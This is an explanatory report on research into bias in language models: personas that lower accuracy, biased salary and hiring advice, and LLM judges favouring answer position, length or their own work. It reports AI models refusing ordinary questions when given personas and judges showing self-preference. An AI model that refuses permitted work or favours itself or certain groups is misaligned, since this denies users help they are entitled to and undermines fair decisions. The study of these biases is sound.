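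Some of the errors were refusals. When playing a disabled person, the model would apologise and write "I am unable to perform mathematical calculations". As a Trump supporter, it declined a chemistry question, saying it believed in supporting the President's policies rather than focusing on science. Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors and 49% of the religious persona's, but less than 11% for the personas defined by race, gender or politics.

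To find the less visible errors, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas on only the questions both had answered. The Trump supporter still scored 39% below the Obama supporter on college mathematics. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a single run of 99 questions, but large gaps also remained between other pairs. Each wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake, so readers can detect the prejudice only by comparing the personas' scores across many questions.

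The instructions alone don't explain why the model answered worse as a disabled person. One of them read "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", so a model playing a small child should fail at chemistry. But using a wheelchair doesn't make anyone worse at history, so worse answers would follow the instruction only on the assumption that disabled people know less.

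### Twelve prompts against the bias

Gupta and colleagues tried 12 ways of rewording the prompt to remove the bias. They tested each on two pairs of personas, using four subjects per pair. The table gives the average relative drop across the four subjects.

| Change to the persona prompt | Disabled persona, compared with able-bodied | Religious persona, compared with atheist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% lower | 53% lower |
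| Don't refuse to answer | 48% | 51% |
| Exert yourself to answer; refusing is unacceptable | 26% | 46% |
| Make every effort, within the scope of the role | 39% | 83% |
| Do your best, within the confines of the role | 51% | 71% |
| Make no stereotypical assumptions about the role | 35% | 40% |
| Don't let stereotypes influence your view of the role | 33% | 44% |
| Bear in mind that the role is as able as any human | 25% | 54% |
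| Treat the role as being as competent as any human | 25% | 59% |
| Give the persona "domain expertise" | 48% | 64% |
| Give the persona the required domain-specific skills | 26% | 74% |
| Make the persona an expert in the subject | 50% | 20% |
| Name the profession, such as "a physically disabled historian" | 6% | 1% |

The researchers concluded that general instructions had little or no effect. This slightly understates their effect, since several of them cut the disabled persona's gap by more than 40%. But none of those reduced the religious persona's gap much, and some widened it. The two warnings about stereotypes, which come closest to an impartiality instruction, removed about a fifth of the gap.

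Naming a profession worked far better than the warnings did. The warnings were instructions for the same character to behave differently, while naming a historian gave the model a different character to play, one who knows history. This may only have overridden one stereotype with a stronger one. The deployer also has to know the task in advance, which is easy for a history test but hard for a general chatbot.

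These results are dated, because all four models are from 2023. The models differed greatly, and newer releases were not always fairer. In GPT-4-Turbo, five of the 12 personas tested scored significantly differently from the baseline. In the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, all 12 did, with larger drops than in the June version.

### Larger and later studies

A persona can change a score just by changing the wording of the prompt. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, checked for this by comparing 162 personas with 30 versions of the phrase "helpful assistant". In all seven models, the personas moved scores more than the rewordings did. On a test of popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored almost 39 percentage points higher as an asexual person than as a person with a fascist ideology. Averaged over three tests, the gap between the best and worst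 personas was 21 points in GPT-3.5 and under 5 in GPT-4.

The most extreme results in such a long list exaggerate the typical effect, and a convincing simulation of a fascist probably should express some false beliefs. The refusals are harder to justify. Gemma-7b, a small Google model, refused 29% of requests as a "black person" but only 3% as an "african-american person". A deliberate policy on racial role-play would be unlikely to treat the two so differently. "Black person" was the most refused racial persona in five of the seven models. Among other small models, *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports refusal rates of up to 4% in Llama-3.2-3B and below 0.11% in Qwen2.5-7B, so refusal rates depend heavily on the model.

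By 2025 the effect on test scores had almost disappeared in some models. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko et al., 2025) gave personas to four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini, and asked them 1,800 multiple-choice questions. Only five of 720 comparisons between personas were statistically significant, fewer than the 36 or so that chance alone could produce at the usual 5% threshold.

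Newer results on factual questions are similar. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested ten personas on questions about the Igbo people of Nigeria. The gap between personas was at most 0.8 points in the models it classes as frontier. In the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 4.7 points, between a professor and a widowed woman. Adding a persona raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

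Personas still matter when there is no correct answer. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was on a five-point scale. They compared each model's ratings with those of real people from various groups, and then repeated the test after telling the model to answer as a member of the group. The score runs from 0 to 1:

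similarity = 1 − (average number of steps the ratings must move to match) ÷ 4

If a third of a model's ratings had to move by one step, the similarity would be 1 − 0.33/4, or about 0.92.

Telling an instruction-tuned model, the kind people use as an assistant, to answer as a Black person made its ratings less like those of Black people. The similarity in offensiveness ratings fell by 0.074, equivalent to moving 30% of the ratings one step in the wrong direction. Black raters found the comments more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the persona raised the models' ratings by more, by 0.080. Women's ratings were nearly average, yet the "woman" persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

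Profiles improved the match for every group in the pre-trained versions of the same models, which suggests that post-training caused the problem. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall but did not respond better to a profile. The 23 models have at most 70 billion parameters and do not include the strongest commercial systems of 2026.

Power may matter too. Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, had five small models write dialogue for characters in 100 invented situations. In half of them, the speaker had power over the other person, for example as a supervisor deciding whether a project could go ahead. The quality of the replies varied 10% to 56% more between identities in these situations, depending on the model. GPT-4o mini, one of the five models tested, judged the quality, and the 56% was its own result. The finding is a reason for caution when using a model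 to make decisions about people, though the scenarios differed in more than power.

### When the user has the identity

A model may also learn who its user is, from the conversation or from a memory feature. Biased answers then cannot be excused as faithful role-play, because nobody has asked the model to adopt a persona.

Language models can give different salary advice depending on the identity a user states. Sorokovikova and colleagues had users state their sex, ethnicity or migrant status and ask what salary to request for a job in Denver, repeating each question 30 times. They found significant differences in 111 of 400 comparisons between identities, and the models often advised women to ask for substantially less than men. In 35 of 40 tests, the models suggested significantly higher salaries to a "male Asian expatriate" than to a "female Hispanic refugee". The models may have been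 reflecting real pay gaps, but a woman who follows such advice starts the negotiation with a lower request.

Identity affected the salary advice more than the test scores, but the two experiments differed both in the task and in who had the identity. The model had it in the test, and the user had it in the salary question. Another experiment in the paper helps to separate these factors. Users with a stated sex answered the test questions, and the model said whether each answer was correct. The differences were more frequent than in the first test but still limited, and every significant one favoured women, including when their answers were wrong. The kind of task therefore seems to matter, as well as who has the identity.

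Identity can also affect technical work. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model gpt-oss-120B on programming problems, using 18 descriptions of the developer being assisted that varied nationality, gender and experience. Gemini's solutions were correct 1.5 percentage points less often than with a neutral prompt, while gpt-oss improved by 3.4% to 5.7% with every description. An improvement with every description can't be prejudice against one group, and may just be an effect of the longer prompt. To detect unequal treatment, a tester has to compare results for different developers with each other, as well as with the neutral prompt.

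In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for 18 identities and tested an impartiality instruction. Their system prompt gave the model both a role, "an objective assistant", and a rule, to answer "without using or assuming any user identity, demographics, or persona".

They measure bias as the average distance between each identity's score and the mean for all 18. If three identities scored 80, 81 and 82, the mean would be 81 and the bias 0.67 points. The table shows the bias without and with the instruction.

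| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3 8B | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions | 0.89 → 0.73 | 1.50 → 1.55 | 0.86 → 0.63 | −11% |
| General knowledge | 0.35 → 0.37 | 4.48 → 0.61 | 0.52 → 0.49 | −73% |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.40 → 0.34 | 0.65 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.56 | −10% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.38 → 0.44 | 0.83 → 1.41 | 0.41 → 0.28 | +32% |

The 73% comes almost entirely from gpt-oss. Without that model, the reduction on general knowledge would be 2%. Across the 12 combinations of model and test, the instruction reduced the bias in seven and increased it in five. Many of the changes are small enough to be noise, since even a model unaffected by identity would not score exactly the same on every run.

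Zhang and colleagues also had another model delete the user's identity from the question wherever it was irrelevant, before the first model answered. This reduced the bias in all 12 combinations, and the average reduction for each test was between 57% and 89%. Some of the reduction follows from the method itself, because 18 questions that differ only in identity become nearly the same question once the identity is deleted.

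As with anonymous résumés, the difficulty is deciding which details are irrelevant. In a check of 500 rewritten questions, human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the decisions. The mistakes included deleting "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. The method also handles only identities the user states, not clues to identity in writing style or earlier conversation.

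### Is any persona neutral?

A few words could make ChatGPT-3.5 fail at chemistry, so conditioning is clearly powerful, but that doesn't mean other words would make a model neutral. Leaving the persona out doesn't make it neutral either, because the model then answers as its default Assistant, which has its own leanings.

When given no profile, the models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested agreed most closely with White, college-educated raters. The instruction-tuned models' similarity score was 0.047 higher with White raters than with Black raters, which is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step.

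Tan and Lee looked for the models' default persona by adding identities to a prompt and measuring how much the reply changed. Middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, white, atheist and centrist identities tended to change it least, so they inferred that the models already wrote as such a person. In the abstract, they also describe this person as male, but their detailed results are split between male and female. The inference is also uncertain because a label such as "centrist" may change the reply little simply because it carries little information.

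Models show different defaults when asked to invent people. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), older models created characters from answers to a personality test. The characters were mostly agnostic or outside the major faiths, and none were Muslim or Jewish. Most were centrist or progressive, although two Llama models made a third or more of theirs conservative. About 29% of GPT-4o's characters were non-binary, which does not suggest a male default. The default appears to depend on the model and on how researchers look for it.

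A model with no persona is sometimes more prejudiced than the same model with one. Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked 193 prompts from least to most biased on a test of social stereotypes, averaging over their models, and the prompt with no persona came 165th. Most of the assigned personas did better, though the differences in score were modest. Personas were also less biased about their own group than about others, partly because they chose their own group when the text gave no basis for any choice, which made them less accurate. A low bias score can therefore reflect favouritism that runs against the usual stereotype.

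Whether a model can be neutral depends on the task. A chemistry question has the same answer for everyone, so a neutral model answers it correctly whoever is asking. Offensiveness ratings, however, can differ between groups. Suppose 80 people rate a comment 2 out of 5 and 20 people from another group rate it 4. A model could answer 2.4, the average of all the raters, or 3, which is equally far from both groups. Both answers are defensible, and the deployer has to choose between them whatever persona the model is given.

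A character can have leanings and still fill an impartial role. One loan officer may be stricter than another, yet both can treat the two applicants in a counterfactual pair alike. A persona that agrees with White raters about rude comments might still give Black and White applicants the same decisions, but only a test of those decisions would show whether it does.

The shrinking effect of personas on test scores is ambiguous for the same reason. Newer models may have learned that a persona's religion is irrelevant to chemistry questions, but still respond fully to a relevant role, such as a judge's. Or they may respond less to roles in general, in which case an instruction to be impartial would also affect them less.

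## Language models told to grade as an impartial judge

Developers already use language models on a large scale to grade other models' answers. Human graders are slow and expensive, so a company that wants to compare two chatbots, or choose which replies to reinforce in training, often asks another model which answer is better. The prompt commonly tells this model to act as an impartial judge. That wording goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which helped make the method standard.

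In the usual procedure, the judge reads a question and two answers, labelled A and B, and writes which one is better. In another version, it reads a single answer and gives it a score. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from members of the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

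They also described three biases. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, such as first. Length bias is a tendency to favour longer answers regardless of quality. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own answers. In 2023 they thought some of these biases were minor or correctable. But high agreement with people doesn't rule them out, because a judge that favours long answers will agree more often with people who favour them too.

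### Swapping the answers

Position bias is the easiest of the three to detect, because a tester can show the judge the same two answers in both orders. The two versions form a counterfactual pair: they differ only in order, which should not affect the verdict. For example, if models A and B each answer the same 100 questions, the judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order.

| Winner with A shown first | Winner with B shown first | Number of questions |
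|---|---|---|
| A | A | 45 |
| B | B | 25 |
| A | B | 25 |
| B | A | 5 |

A won 70 times when it came first but only 50 times when B did, so the order alone changed A's win rate by 20 percentage points. A tester who had always put A first would have reported that A won 70–30. The judge picked the same answer in both orders on only 70 questions, and A won 45 of those. On 25 others it chose whichever answer came first, and on five it chose whichever came second.

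Judges tested in 2026 still have this bias. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of the answers in 500 pairs and found that Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on 12.6% of them, Gemma 4 26B on 16.3% and gpt-oss-120b on 20%. The answers in some of these pairs were probably so close in quality that any small change could have changed the verdict.

The test for length bias used mathematics problems with one correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 94% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95% and Gemma 76.4%. Length bias explains at most the remaining errors, since a judge can also get the mathematics wrong.

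In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated bias from ordinary error by adding a misleading cue and counting how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong. When they made the worse answer longer and the better one shorter, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 11.2% of its correct verdicts, DeepSeek-R1 22.5% and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo 66%. When they moved the better answer from first place to second, the rates were 9.6%, 7.9% and 52.8%, respectively.

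These percentages make the better judges look more biased than they are, because they leave out verdicts that change from wrong to right. Across all 12 biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. Its accuracy therefore fell by only about 2 points, and much of its apparent bias was instability. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

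Auto-J-13B, a small model trained specifically to grade, still reversed 73.8% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer was longer.

### When does a judge deserve to prefer itself?

Self-preference is harder to measure because a good model's answers may be better than the alternatives. If a judge picks its own answer 70% of the time, the reason could be bias or the quality of its answers.

One solution is to compare only answers of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 questions. Two other models scored the answers out of 10, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders. They counted how often each model chose its own answer both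 times, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself, choosing its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, about 31 points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias and chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%. Seven of the 20 models were poor at recognising even a clearly better answer, so their results mean little. Among the other 13, six favoured themselves, four favoured other models and three were close to neutral.

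The baseline corrects for position bias, but not fully for the judge's stylistic preferences. If a judge prefers bullet points and also writes in them, its own answer has an advantage in every comparison, whereas the designated answer in the baseline has one only some of the time. The judge would then appear to favour itself even if it could not tell which answer was its own.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

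Several models scored their own selections above the others, including Kimi K2.6 by 1.09 points and GPT-5.5 by 0.86 points. But nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high scores, so Kimi's high scores for itself were not necessarily self-preference. The researchers therefore estimated how good each model's selections were and how high each judge tended to score, then checked whether judges scored their own selections higher than those estimates predicted. Under this method, a judge that rates its own selections one point above the rest shows no self-preference if the other judges also rate those selections one point higher.

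The extra credit was 0.18 points across all ten judges, and 0.003 after the researchers dropped two judges that used two adjacent scores for at least 81% of their ratings. A second analysis kept all ten, which avoids the risk of dropping judges to get a preferred result, and also found no significant average effect. But it found large differences between judges, so biases in opposite directions could be cancelling out.

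### One line that tells a model who it is

A judge model that can't identify its own answer can hardly favour it for being its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested the effect of giving models an identity in the prompt. The study ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight widely used models.

Most of the experiments used a word task similar in purpose to the Implicit Association Test. The model received a list of good words, such as "love" and "peace", and bad words, such as "war" and "agony", and had to write "GPT" or "Gemini" after each. A model with no preference would match its own name with good words, and its rival's name with bad words, about half the time. On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 made these matches between 87% and 98% of the time.

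GPT-4o's preference disappeared when the researchers used the API instead of the website, with figures of 51% and 53%, depending on the rival. This was probably because the website gave the model a system prompt that began by saying it was ChatGPT, and the API did not. Without that prompt, GPT-4o answered "Claude 2.0" when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was.

This accident allowed Lehr and colleagues to assign identities to the models. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 94.3% of its word choices when one line of the prompt said that it was ChatGPT, and in 0.2% when the line said that it was Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured Gemini over GPT 98.9% of the time under its own name and 55.6% of the time when the prompt called it ChatGPT, so its preference for Gemini nearly disappeared but did not reverse. The models also favoured "Kingo", an invented model, when the prompt gave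 them that name.

A model's associations need not affect its decisions. Lehr and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs but did not systematically favour men when choosing people for them. They therefore also asked the models to rate a marketing job candidate, a security product and a medical chatbot. The candidate's profile praised one model and dismissed another, and each product ran on one of those two models.

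When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave a score of 5.17 out of 7 to the candidate who praised GPT and 5.00 to the one who praised Claude. When told it was Claude, it gave them 5.05 and 5.14. Across the three tasks, the models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. The differences were usually less than a quarter of a point, enough to decide between two similar candidates but not to put a weak one above a strong one.

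### Adding "be neutral and unbiased"

Lehr and colleagues then repeated some of the experiments with a system prompt that still gave the model an identity, but also told it that it was a helpful assistant and should be neutral, or neutral and unbiased.

On the word task, the instruction had no measurable effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Under its own name, it favoured itself 98.9% of the time without the instruction, 97.8% with "neutral" and 98.7% with "neutral and unbiased". GPT-4o's figure under its own name fell from 94.3% to 85.5% with "neutral" and 83.5% with "neutral and unbiased". Since an unbiased model would score 50% on this task, the stronger wording removed about a quarter of the bias. When the prompt gave GPT-4o the name Gemini, almost all of its bias towards Gemini remained.

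For the ratings, the researchers measured how much the gap between the two options changed when the identity changed. For example, GPT-4o rated the job candidate who praised GPT 0.17 points higher than the other candidate under one identity and 0.09 points lower under the second, a shift of 0.26 points.

| Task | Model | Shift without the instruction | Shift with "neutral and unbiased" |
|---|---|---|---|
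| Job candidate | GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Job candidate | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Security product | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Security product | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Medical chatbot | GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Medical chatbot | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Only the first change is statistically significant. It is a 40% reduction, though Lehr and colleagues call it slight, and it occurred in the task most like an ordinary decision about a person. The same model with the same instruction showed no reduction on the medical chatbot. By another measure in the paper, the models favoured the option matching their identity 66.1% of the time without the instruction and 64.9% with it.

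### Is the preference just role-play?

Lehr and colleagues conclude from this that the preference for ChatGPT is more fundamental than role-play. They reason that if a model favours ChatGPT only because the prompt has cast it as ChatGPT, it should stop when the prompt casts it as unbiased, but the model mostly kept favouring it.

The inference is weak because the researchers never removed the original role. They told the model "You are ChatGPT" and then asked it to be neutral. A model could follow both instructions by playing a loyal product that considers itself fair. Models can keep role-playing despite such a request, as they mostly did when Gupta and colleagues added warnings against stereotypes to their persona prompts.

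The word task also has no good way to be neutral, because the model had to choose one name for every word and was told not to answer at random. Refusing is a reasonable response from an unbiased assistant. GPT-4o never refused without these instructions, but it refused 91 of 480 times with "neutral" and 65 times with "neutral and unbiased". The percentages exclude these refusals, so they understate the instruction's effect.

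A separate experiment offers better support for Lehr and colleagues. They replaced the models' names with words such as "me" and "them" and used no system prompt, so the models weren't following an assigned role. GPT-4o still matched "me" words with good ones at least 97% of the time, and Gemini did so about 80% of the time. But if the persona selection model is right, a model without a system prompt is still playing its default Assistant. People also tend to write well of themselves, so most characters a model learns from human text would associate "me" with "good". On that view, the preference is both deeply learned and part of a role, and the experiments can't separate the two.

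Telling models "You are not ChatGPT" never made them favour ChatGPT nearly as much as telling them "You are ChatGPT". This supports the idea that identity matters, not just the mention of a name. However, the results depended heavily on wording. When told it was not Gemini, GPT-4o favoured GPT 77% of the time with one phrasing and 38% with another.

Whatever the explanation, anyone who used either model to compare AI products and relied on the word "unbiased" to make the comparison fair would have got a biased comparison.

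### Newer judges and the word "your"

The two models in the neutrality experiments are several generations old, but newer ones also respond to statements about identity. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled story selections as either the judge's own or another language model's, whether or not this was true. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when it was labelled as the judge's own. All ten judges showed the effect, and the true source of the selection made no significant difference.

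The judges favoured work labelled as their own in different ways. Compared with its scores for unlabelled selections, Claude Opus 4.7 raised the scores of work labelled as its own and left the rest almost unchanged. GPT-5.5 lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's. Six judges both raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's.

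When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and overall quality by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered scores for feasibility by about 0.1.

Yin and colleagues found almost no effect of this kind. They had Claude Opus 4.6 review an earlier verdict, which they described as either its own or another model's. The accuracy of its final decisions differed by at most 0.8 points between the two descriptions. Most of their questions had a correct answer, whereas the quality of a story idea is a matter of taste, so a label may have more influence when the model has less other evidence to judge by.

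Together these results suggest that self-preference in current judges depends largely on whether the prompt reveals who wrote what. A deployer can usually leave that information out. Like the orchestra's screen, this doesn't depend on the judge following an instruction to be impartial, but it works less well if the judge can recognise its own style.

### Naming the bias, and looking twice

Other biases can't be prevented by hiding what triggers them, because a judge has to see how long an answer is and what it cites. Yin and colleagues tested two prompting methods for correcting these biases. The first named and explained a specific bias before the model gave its verdict. The second asked the model to review its first verdict for that bias and then decide again.

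They tested seven biases with 500 cases each. Two were position and length, and the other five favoured answers with scholarly citations, confident wording, professional formatting, a cheerful tone or a claim of majority support. For scholarly citations, confident wording and professional formatting, they created the cases themselves by adding the misleading feature to wrong answers and removing it from right ones. A wrong answer might cite an invented study, while the right one said "not totally sure though".

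The table gives the change from the standard prompt in percentage points, first for the named warning and then for the second pass. The change is in how often the judge gave the same verdict in both orders for position bias, and in accuracy for the other biases.

| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | −1.8 / +4.4 | +3.9 / −1.8 | +2.7 / +4.1 |
| Length | +1.2 / +4.6 | −0.6 / +0.8 | −1.0 / +15.2 |
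| Citations | +11.8 / +5.6 | +11.6 / +11.2 | +23.8 / +14.6 |
| Confident wording | 0.0 / +0.4 | +3.6 / +3.8 | +3.6 / +3.4 |
| Formatting | −0.8 / +0.8 | −0.6 / +2.0 | −0.4 / +4.4 |
| Cheerful tone | +4.4 / +3.4 | −0.2 / +3.2 | +2.3 / +3.6 |
| Majority support | +1.4 / +2.0 | +0.6 / +4.4 | +5.6 / +6.0 |

The second pass helped in 20 of the 21 combinations. The warning helped in 13, and about two-thirds of its total benefit came from the citation cases. Many of the smaller changes may be noise, since Claude Opus 4.6's consistency on position after the second pass varied between 91.2% and 92.6% across three nearly identical runs.

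The large gain on citations is also hard to interpret, because the wrong answers always had the invented citations, so a judge that always chose the answer without a citation would have scored 100%. The warning might have led the judge to ignore citations or to distrust them. Both would lead to the same choice in this test, but a judge that distrusted citations would do badly on answers that cite real research. Only the position test avoids this problem, because a judge can't become more consistent by always favouring the second answer instead of the first. On that test, the warning helped two models and hurt the third.

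Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, also found that a specific warning works only sometimes. They showed model judges an irrelevant earlier score for the same text, much as Wistrich and Rachlinski showed human judges an irrelevant award from a television programme. Seeing an earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's score for one summary by 0.43 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and by 0.46 points with a warning to disregard earlier scores. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, but seeing one still lowered GPT-4.1's score.

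The same kind of warning worked on another task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories. An incorrect earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the incorrect label. Kapetanovic and colleagues advise leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt if it isn't needed.

### Why a name might help

Yin and colleagues' standard prompt already told the judge to avoid "any potential bias" and be "as objective as possible". Lord and colleagues gave people almost the same instruction in the 1980s. All the gains in the table are improvements over this prompt. With only this general instruction, Gemma chose the wrong answer in 49% of the citation cases. Adding the warning that named the bias reduced this to about 25%.

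A plausible explanation is that a general instruction to be neutral doesn't define what counts as evidence. Citing a source normally improves an answer, so giving credit for it can seem consistent with being objective. The named warning states that an unverifiable citation does not make an answer more correct, and that a casual answer may be right. It identifies the misleading feature, the direction of the bias and what to assess instead. Some of the benefit may come from these clearer grading criteria rather than from any awareness of bias.

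Yin and colleagues suggest that models have already learned about such biases but don't use that knowledge unless something prompts them to. A further test with Claude Opus 4.6 partly supports this. They asked it to check its first verdict for "any systematic bias", without naming one. For position and tone, this helped about as much as naming the bias. It helped less for length, where accuracy rose by 0.8 points compared with 4.6 when the bias was named, and for citations, where it rose by 2 points compared with 5.6.

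Reviewing a verdict can also lead a model to justify it. One question asked what link a notorious paper on autism had confirmed. The paper, which its journal later retracted, had claimed a link with vaccination. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the answer that repeated this claim. In its review, it noted that the research was fraudulent but decided that its verdict was unbiased because that answer addressed the question more directly. The review corrected 28 of the 106 citation cases the model had got wrong under the standard prompt, while the advance warning corrected 62. The review prompt may have contributed to this difference, since it told the model to report a bias only on clear evidence. But a judge that has already chosen an answer can often find a respectable reason for it, which is also why asking people to consider the opposite works better than asking them to be fair.

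Unlike the citation warning, Lehr and colleagues' instruction was general. It did not mention the model's assigned identity or say that praise for one AI product has no bearing on how well someone would do a marketing job. Yin and colleagues did not include self-preference among their seven biases, so their results can't show whether a specific warning against it would work. A tester could find out by repeating the job-candidate experiment with three prompts: the original, one that adds "be neutral and unbiased", and one that tells the model to disregard which AI system the candidate prefers. If the third prompt removed most of the shift and the second did not, the problem would be the wording of the instruction, not a preference that no instruction could remove.

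## Language models screening job applicants under anti-bias instructions

An employer who screens applications with a language model can tell it in the prompt to disregard race and sex. Employers have legal reasons to want such an instruction to work. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes AI screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The first large test of anti-bias instructions suggested that a sentence or two might be enough to make the model disregard race and sex.

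### Seventy short scenarios

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model write 70 scenarios of about a paragraph, each ending in a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to offer her a job, approve her mortgage or grant her parole. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. The researchers then changed only the person's age, race and gender, and recorded the probability that Claude would answer yes.

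They measured bias as a difference in log odds from a 60-year-old White man:

score = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ is the probability of a yes for someone from another group, and p₀ is the probability for the White man. If he has a 50% chance, a score of 1 means the other person has a 73% chance. A plain difference in percentages can hide bias near the top of the scale, because if 99% of White men get a yes, the rate for another group can be at most one percentage point higher.

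With no anti-bias instruction, Claude favoured women and non-binary people over men, and every other racial group over White people. It was less favourable to people over 60. The racial preferences were smaller when only a name indicated the person's race.

Adding an instruction to the end of the prompt removed most of this bias. Two instructions worked especially well: a statement that the law forbids taking protected characteristics into account, and a statement that the profile included them only because of a technical quirk, with a request that Claude make the decision it would have made without seeing them. Each reduced the average score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into about 54%. The new decisions had a correlation of about .92 with the original ones, so Claude was still distinguishing between people rather than giving everyone the same answer.

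Tamkin and colleagues warned that real decision makers would use longer documents, such as résumés, and that small changes to a prompt might alter the results. In their own data, rewriting the scenarios in other styles, such as a bulleted list or an emotional plea, changed the scores about as much as switching between instructions did.

### A real company's name and culture

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether anti-bias instructions would still work in a more realistic prompt. They used up to 120 real résumés from information technology and gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman. The prompt cast the model as a "candidate screening agent" and asked whether to interview the applicant. It always included one of four anti-bias instructions:

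- **Legal reminder:** discrimination by race, gender or pregnancy is illegal.
- **Two-way warning:** demographic characteristics must not influence the decision, and this rules out favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well as disfavouring them. Tamkin and colleagues wrote this one.
- **Hidden assumptions:** the model should double-check its assessment, and ask whether a requirement the applicant lacks is really necessary for the job.
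- **Long statement:** three paragraphs on equal opportunity, including a warning that a language model might favour one group "even with good intentions".

In a simple setting, the four anti-bias instructions seemed to work. Averaged over the instructions, the racial gap in decisions was under 2 percentage points in all seven models. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4o favouring women by 6.8 points under the hidden-assumptions instruction.

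The researchers then told the models that the job was at Meta, named the cities, and pasted in text about the company's culture from its careers website. The résumés and the anti-bias instructions stayed the same. The table shows how many points higher the interview rate was for Black applicants than for White applicants.

| Model | Legal reminder | Two-way warning | Hidden assumptions | Long statement |
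|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

Every racial gap favoured Black applicants. Most gender gaps were smaller, and nearly all favoured women. The largest average gap, in Mistral, was almost 12 points.

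Naming the bias in the instructions made no consistent difference. The two-way warning and the long statement both included a caution against favouring a group out of good intentions, which is roughly what the models were doing. Across the seven models, the average gap was smallest with the two-way warning, at about 6.4 points, and largest with the long statement, at about 8.4. The best instruction for one model could be among the worst for another. With the legal reminder, GPT-4o had almost no racial gap, while Mistral had one of the largest in the table.

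Every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction, so these figures measure only how biased the models were with that instruction. Without it, the same models might have been more or less biased.

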